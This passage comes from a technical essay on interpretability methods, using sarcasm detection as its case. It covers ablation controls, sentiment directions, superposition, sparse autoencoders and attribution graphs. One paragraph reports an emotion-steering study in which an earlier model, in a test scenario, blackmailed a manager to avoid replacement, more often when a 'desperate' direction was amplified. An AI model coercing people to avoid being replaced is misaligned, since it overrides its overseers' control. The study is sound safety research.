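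A drop is therefore partly built into the method. Zheng and colleagues used separate test sets, and the mask developed on one sarcasm dataset also lowered accuracy on another by 11.63 points, so the effect isn't limited to the development examples. But suppressing almost any large group of neurons strongly enough will lower accuracy, and the paper reports no control that applied the same procedure to random neurons. Without one, we don't know how much of the 10.61-point drop is due to the choice of neurons.

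The comparison with zeroing is also uneven, because adaptive masking starts from ten times as large a share of the neurons and picks them by a different rule. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that gentle suppression works better. Zheng and colleagues argue that gentle suppression avoids triggering compensation, but Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines, which suggests that it doesn't, at least for their task. In the example with the counterweight, halving the neuron's 3.0 to 1.5 also halves the subtraction to 0.6, so the net effect falls by 0.9 instead of 1.5. The counterweight offsets 40% of the loss, the same share as when the neuron is set to zero.

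A good control would match the random neurons to the chosen ones by layer and typical activity. Gong and colleagues did something similar for heads, searching 5,000 random sets of three for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing those sets didn't reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not just on the amount of damage.

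Researchers can also test whether compensation hid the loss by zeroing the sarcasm neurons again while holding the later components that respond to the loss at their normal activations. If the drop becomes much larger, compensation was hiding it. If it stays small, the neurons probably carried little of the signal, and the drop should grow steadily as more of the neurons that jointly encode sarcasm are zeroed. If the parts are instead redundant, so that any one of them is enough (an OR arrangement), zeroing them would have little effect until the last one is gone.

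### Selective, necessary or sufficient

The term "sarcasm neuron" can mean three different things. One is selectivity, which means that the neuron is more active on sarcastic text than on other text. This is a correlation that can be established by recording activations. A neuron that responds to the word "obviously" would probably be selective for sarcasm on Reddit, but switching it off should not change how the network handles "I love being ignored", which doesn't contain that word.

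A component is necessary if the model can't do the task without it. The name movers contribute much of the margin in the intact GPT-2 Small, yet they aren't necessary, because the backups keep the margin up without them. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do IOI after losing any one MLP layer except the first. That layer is necessary for IOI, but probably for much else too. To show that neurons are necessary for sarcasm in particular, you would also have to check that the model can still do other things without them. The table doesn't show, for example, whether masking the sarcasm neurons impairs the model's ability to recognize metaphor.

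A component is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it is enough to produce that behaviour. Zheng and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of the neurons' average activation on target texts while the model read other texts, and the model then assigned the target label to a larger share of them. The neurons can therefore push the model towards answering "sarcastic", but they might do this by favouring the word itself, without helping to detect a clash between praise and situation. In a related experiment, adding activations from sarcasm neurons during emotion recognition helped most with sadness. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a shared restraint in expression, though the result could look the same if the model had become more inclined to answer "sadness".

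The results give some evidence that the neurons are selective for sarcasm and that manipulating them is enough to change the label. The evidence that they are necessary is weak, because simply setting them to zero had little effect and the stronger method was not compared with the same intervention on randomly chosen neurons.

### Does finding a component tell you where to edit?

Someone who locates a property in a model often wants to change it, but its location may not show where best to make the change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising, then edited MLP weights at different layers to replace each fact with a new one. The tracing results did not show which layer was best to edit, and edits worked in layers where tracing had not placed the fact. In one variant of the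 editing problem, the tracing results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

In the thousand-neuron code, each neuron supplies only 0.1% of the signal, yet you can cancel the whole signal by changing one neuron's activation by $-s/d_i$, or about −31.6$s$, which is a thousand times its normal value. The edit works because the later layers depend only on the sum. Such an extreme value would probably disrupt other things. The edit's success doesn't show that the neuron stored the property, so in this example the answer to the title question of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) is no.

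Where an edit works also depends on what the following layers do with it. Patrawala and colleagues note that steering a model sometimes requires setting a feature to as much as ten times its highest observed activation, and suggest that the next layer may be cancelling part of the change. They propose intervening along directions that the next layer does not cancel. A map of the neurons selective for sarcasm is therefore at best a list of places to try. Researchers still have to test edits at several layers, on both sincere and sarcastic remarks.

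## Do directions and learned features make attribution possible again?

In the thousand-neuron code, each neuron supplies 0.1% of the signal, but the signal $s$ is a single number. The property is therefore no longer spread out if you analyze the direction instead of the neurons. You can read $s$, or remove or replace it and measure a single effect on the output. This gives attribution a better unit to score, but it doesn't explain how the model computed $s$, which is most of the difficulty with sarcasm.

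### More properties than neurons

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three properties if they rarely occur together. Place the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

A property's readout is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that property's direction. If only property 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Later neurons that treat negative readouts as zero recover the correct strength for each property. If properties 1 and 2 are both present, each with strength 1, their readouts drop to 0.5, so both can still be detected, but less clearly. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel, and the activations are the same as if none were present.

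This is superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it works because the directions needn't be at right angles. It is much easier in large spaces. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 100 other properties are active with strength 1, they disturb a readout by about $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx 0.16$, compared with a signal of 1.

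The small example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret, since an activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could come from property 2 or property 3.

### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for such a direction in GPT-2, Pythia and several other model families. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They sorted these vectors into two clusters, without using labels, and took the line between the cluster centres as a direction. They also trained a logistic regression to separate positive from negative, and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction along which swapping activations between a positive and a negative review changed the output most. These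 methods gave very similar directions.

To test a direction of length 1, they patched only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot d)\,d + (a_{\text{other}}\cdot d)\,d,$$

where $a_{\text{other}}$ comes from the review with the opposite sentiment. The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b at the best layer. A change of 100% means that the logit difference between positive and negative answers reversed its sign and kept its size.

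| Direction | Change, template | Change, real reviews | Answers reversed, template | Answers reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Clusters | 67.2% | 22.1% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction that DAS learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template reversed more than half of the answers on phrases from real film reviews, a strong result for a single number in a vector of thousands. The other two directions reversed about one answer in six.

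Removing the direction also made the model much less accurate. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and replaced the component along the DAS direction with its average, at every token and in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Doing the same with random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On longer IMDB reviews, removing the DAS direction lowered accuracy to 57%.

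A sentiment direction doesn't identify sarcasm, because a model that interpreted both "I hate being ignored" and "I love being ignored" correctly would represent both as negative. But the toy function $f$ also computes sentiment, so the direction could at least show whether the model had carried out the reversal.

### Sentiment stored in commas

The model represented sentiment at commas, full stops and names as well as at words like "great" and "terrible", which Tigges and colleagues call summarisation. When they removed the sentiment direction at commas alone, accuracy on the film reviews fell from 100% to 82%. Removing it everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, so they describe the commas as accounting for nearly half of the direction's total effect. The share is only about a quarter when measured by logit difference, which fell by 18% when they removed the direction at commas and by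 71% when they removed it everywhere.

A second experiment used short stories that begin "Jack loves parties" or "Jack hates parties" and end "Jack feels very". Patching only what the attention heads read from the opening phrases changed the logit difference by 38%. Patching only what they read from the commas and full stops changed it by 37%, and patching everything changed it by 75%. The two separate effects add up almost exactly to the total, probably in part because the experiment froze the attention patterns, which removes one source of interaction. Punctuation also mattered more over longer distances. Full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the opening phrase when no filler text followed it, and 1.15 times with 22 tokens of filler.

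So a map of the model's internal activity could correctly show a comma as one of the most important positions, even though a comma has no meaning related to parties or films. The score reflects what the model has stored at that position. The same may be true of the delimiters in the Llama-2 sarcasm detector.

In models like GPT-2 and Pythia, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The vector at "love" is therefore identical in "I love being ignored" and "I love being thanked", in every layer. A map of the sentiment direction would colour "love" the same in both sentences, however capable the model is. Any sign that "ignored" reverses the sentiment has to appear at "ignored" or later, perhaps at the full stop.

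Negation is easier to see because "never" usually comes before the word it reverses. Tigges and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 27 examples such as "You never fail". When they used the cluster direction, the reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of the examples.

### Eight grams of Tylenol

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each word's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations vary on neutral text.

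One of their tests is structured much like a sarcastic remark. A user writes "I feel really great right now", says they took some Tylenol and the pain is gone, and asks for more. The two versions of the message differ only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference between them. In later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the dangerous dose, most of all at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The danger can't be attributed to any single word, since "8" is harmless in other contexts and "great" suggests the user is fine.

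This is good evidence that a large model can represent something that depends on how the parts of a message fit together. The representation again appears at a neutral token, a colon. Across eight prompts, readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with readings in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

The directions also affect behaviour. In a test scenario where an earlier version of the model could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such effects don't imply that the model feels anything. The effects also don't show how the model worked out that 8,000 mg is dangerous. The reading rises in late layers, after some earlier components have related the dose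 to the drug, and the direction doesn't identify those components.

### One property, several directions

Rhetorical questions are closer to sarcasm than film reviews are, because a question like "Who would ever agree with this?" also isn't meant literally. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained linear probes on activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, using questions from Twitter and Reddit. Given one rhetorical and one sincere question, the best probes ranked the rhetorical one higher 80% to 90% of the time. The rate was 70% to 80% when probes were trained on one site and tested on the other.

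The rankings don't support the inference that the models have a single direction for rhetorical questions. When Yao and colleagues applied probes from the two sites to the same questions, the tops of the two rankings often had less than a third of their questions in common. Even two kinds of probe trained on the same site shared only about 40% of their top fifth, where unrelated rankings would share 20%. The probes seem to have picked up different cues that predict the same label. Some responded to a stance running through a longer argument and others to the local wording of a question.

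Sarcasm is at least as varied. A probe trained on "/s" comments might find a direction for the words "obviously" and "totally", while one trained on the flight sentences might find a direction for praise in a bad situation. Both would be sarcasm directions in the sense that they predict the label.

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples of one kind of text is weak evidence that the model itself has the category the probe was trained to identify. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify a speaker's emotion in generated dialogues, including some in which the speaker hid it. On held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, the probe was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion, and they suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

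### A patch through an idle pathway

A causal test can also mislead, especially when researchers choose the direction because of its effect. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for sarcastic text and −1 for sincere text, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in all ordinary text, but raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1. The model uses neither coordinate to label sarcasm.

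Now patch along the diagonal direction $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from the sarcastic activation $(1,0)$ into the sincere one $(-1,0)$:

$$a' = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1).$$

The output rises by 1 because the patch combines a coordinate that correlates with sarcasm but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but is normally idle. Patching either coordinate alone changes nothing, and neither does patching the whole vector. The rise makes the direction seem to carry sarcasm, a problem that Lange, Makelov and Nanda described in 2023 as an interpretability illusion.

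Ablation doesn't rule it out either. Removing the diagonal component from $(1,0)$ leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$, and the output falls by 0.5.

DAS is vulnerable to this problem because it searches for the direction with the largest effect. The sentiment result is still fairly well supported. The cluster method doesn't use effects to choose a direction. In the example, it would find only the unused first coordinate, and patching along that direction would change nothing. In Pythia, patching along the direction it found did change the output. Replacing the whole vector at the commas with its average also lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 for the single direction, while the same whole-vector replacement has no effect in the example. Some of the gap between DAS and the other methods could still come from idle pathways.

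### Learning the dictionary

All the directions so far required someone to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what to look for. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where each $v_i$ is a learned direction, or feature, $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training makes the error small and also penalises the total activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. The dictionary is much larger than the space. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 features per coordinate for Pythia-70M and eight for Gemma-2-2B.

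For the layer with two neurons and three properties, a successful autoencoder would learn $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. It would convert the neuron activations $(-0.5, 0.87)$, which mean little by themselves, into "property 2, strength 1". It would still detect none of the properties when all three are present and cancel out.

Once the features have been learned, attribution works as it did for neurons. Marks and colleagues treat every $f_i$ as a component of the model and estimate its effect from gradients. They keep the features with the largest effects, add the connections between them, and call the result a feature circuit.

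They tested this on subject–verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The girl that the teacher sees" with "has" and "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have". When they set everything outside the circuit to its average, about 100 features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 features and 50,000 neurons. People also rated Pythia's features as easier to interpret than its neurons.

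Circuits small enough for a person to read explain much less. For the sentences about the teacher, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until few enough features remained to label by hand. This left 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and each circuit explained 21% of the model's performance. They still found a sensible mechanism, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the relative clause.

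### Errors and frozen attention

The error $\varepsilon(x)$ also gets a node in the circuit. An error node has as many dimensions as the activation, so it can contain any number of properties that the dictionary missed. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance collapsed. If sarcasm was rare in the text used to train an autoencoder, the dictionary may have no feature for it, and the circuit would then attribute part of a sarcastic label to "error".

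Attribution graphs also describe the computation inside the MLPs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for building these graphs in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The graphs use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. The method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they had on the prompt. With those fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, and one backward pass computes them all exactly.

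This makes contributions add up again, as in the additive word model, but only for a network whose heads can no longer change where they attend. Suppose a model computes the toy function $f$ with two heads. The first copies the sentiment of "love" to the end of the sentence, the second copies the opposite sentiment, and whether "being ignored" is present determines which head attends to "love". In the frozen network, the second head always attends to "love", so "love" contributes −1 and "being ignored" contributes 0. Freezing the attention therefore results in one of the arbitrary ways of dividing the interaction between the two expressions.

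Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs often miss features that matter for attention, and that a graph may fail to capture important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. They mention newer work that adds dictionaries for attention or the residual stream. The missing attention features matter more for a property that depends on combining two words than for recalling a fact about a single name.

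### The same sparsity in ordinary neurons

The case for learned features rests partly on the claim that neurons are a poor alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that claim in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as "neurons", although the MLP has already mixed its neurons' activations together by that point. The circuits are about 100 times smaller if you use the activations themselves, just after the nonlinear step.

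The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a scoring method that needs a single backward pass and treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. On the same agreement tasks, about 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons (about 0.04%) were enough for nearly perfect scores. The model still favored the right verb when only those neurons varied normally, but not when the researchers fixed them at their average values. This result closes the gap between neurons and autoencoder features, without any error nodes.

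This is consistent with superposition. A neuron can help represent dozens of properties and still be one of the few that matter for a given contrast, because most of those properties are the same in both prompts. "The parent" and "The parents" differ only in grammatical number, which a single word usually determines. The test also leaves all the attention heads running, so 200 neurons are enough only in combination with them.

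Their other main case is closer to a property that no single word has. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to combine "Texas", which the question doesn't mention, with "capital". Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons for this prompt and picked out 23 whose descriptions fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So a few dozen neurons can play a large part in a joint computation.

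It is unclear whether this extends to sarcasm. The capital questions share a template and have one correct answer each, while sarcastic remarks can combine almost any praise with almost any misfortune. The neurons that respond to a cancelled flight may have nothing in common with those that respond to a doggy bag. If so, each sentence could have a small circuit even if sarcasm in general involves thousands of neurons. RelP also freezes the attention patterns when it scores neurons, so it may undervalue those that influence where a head attends. A good test would be to run RelP on the pairs of flight sentences and see how much the circuits overlap between situations. This would select neurons by their effect, whereas the ablation study selected its "sarcasm neurons" by when they were active.

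### When a feature is active and what it does

Learned features have the same weakness, because researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how well the words most strongly associated with a feature match the texts that activate it and, separately, the text it makes the model write. Features in Gemma-2 rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network mostly detected words, and those in the last third mostly promoted them. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly.

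Choosing features by their effect on the output roughly doubled steering success in one test. On the benchmark AxBench, it raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer but only from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Asking for the desired topic in the prompt scored 1.07.

A feature's label can be wrong even when a first causal test seems to confirm it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activated the feature most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature moderately replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and amplifying it further removed them altogether. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent,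 but a similar switch in Gemma-2-2B was clean.

The OR arrangement also appeared among three of their learned features. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they suppressed any one of the three, but when they suppressed all three, it often wrote the outline of a recipe with placeholder words where the ingredients should be. Their strict test for placeholders flagged 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

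A feature labelled "sarcasm" could therefore make the model write sarcastically without helping it recognise sarcasm in others.

### Tracing a reading back to the words

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that predicts sarcasm on many kinds of text and changes the model's answer when patched. The researcher can then attribute the output to one part, the value $s$ on that direction. But $s$ is a function of the words. If $s$ is high for "I love being ignored" and low when either "love" or "being ignored" is missing, dividing it between those two expressions is the same problem as dividing the original output. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats linear probes as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations.

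A learned feature can at least reveal that part of a model requires a combination of words. Imagine a "praise for something bad" feature whose input is 1 from "love", 1 from "ignored" and −1.5 from a constant. The total is 0.5, so the feature is active. Removing either word lowers the total to −0.5 and turns the feature off. An attribution graph would show a contribution of 1 from each word, which is correct for the feature's input. But this doesn't mean each word is responsible for half of the sarcasm, since removing either one eliminates all of it.

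*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) traces how a model combines two pieces of information about sentiment. The researchers gave GPT-2 and other models prompts like "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and looked for the parts that produce "bad". They found two competing mechanisms. A few attention heads, including two in layer 10 of GPT-2, preserve the original word, while a circuit of MLP layers and heads combines "good" with the label "Negative" and promotes the opposite word. Adjusting key heads made the models reverse the sentiment more often, which supports this account. The study therefore explains how the model produces the reversal, not just where the result can be read. But the prompt states that the sentiment should be negative, whereas in "I love being ignored" the model has to infer this from the fact that being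 ignored is usually unpleasant.
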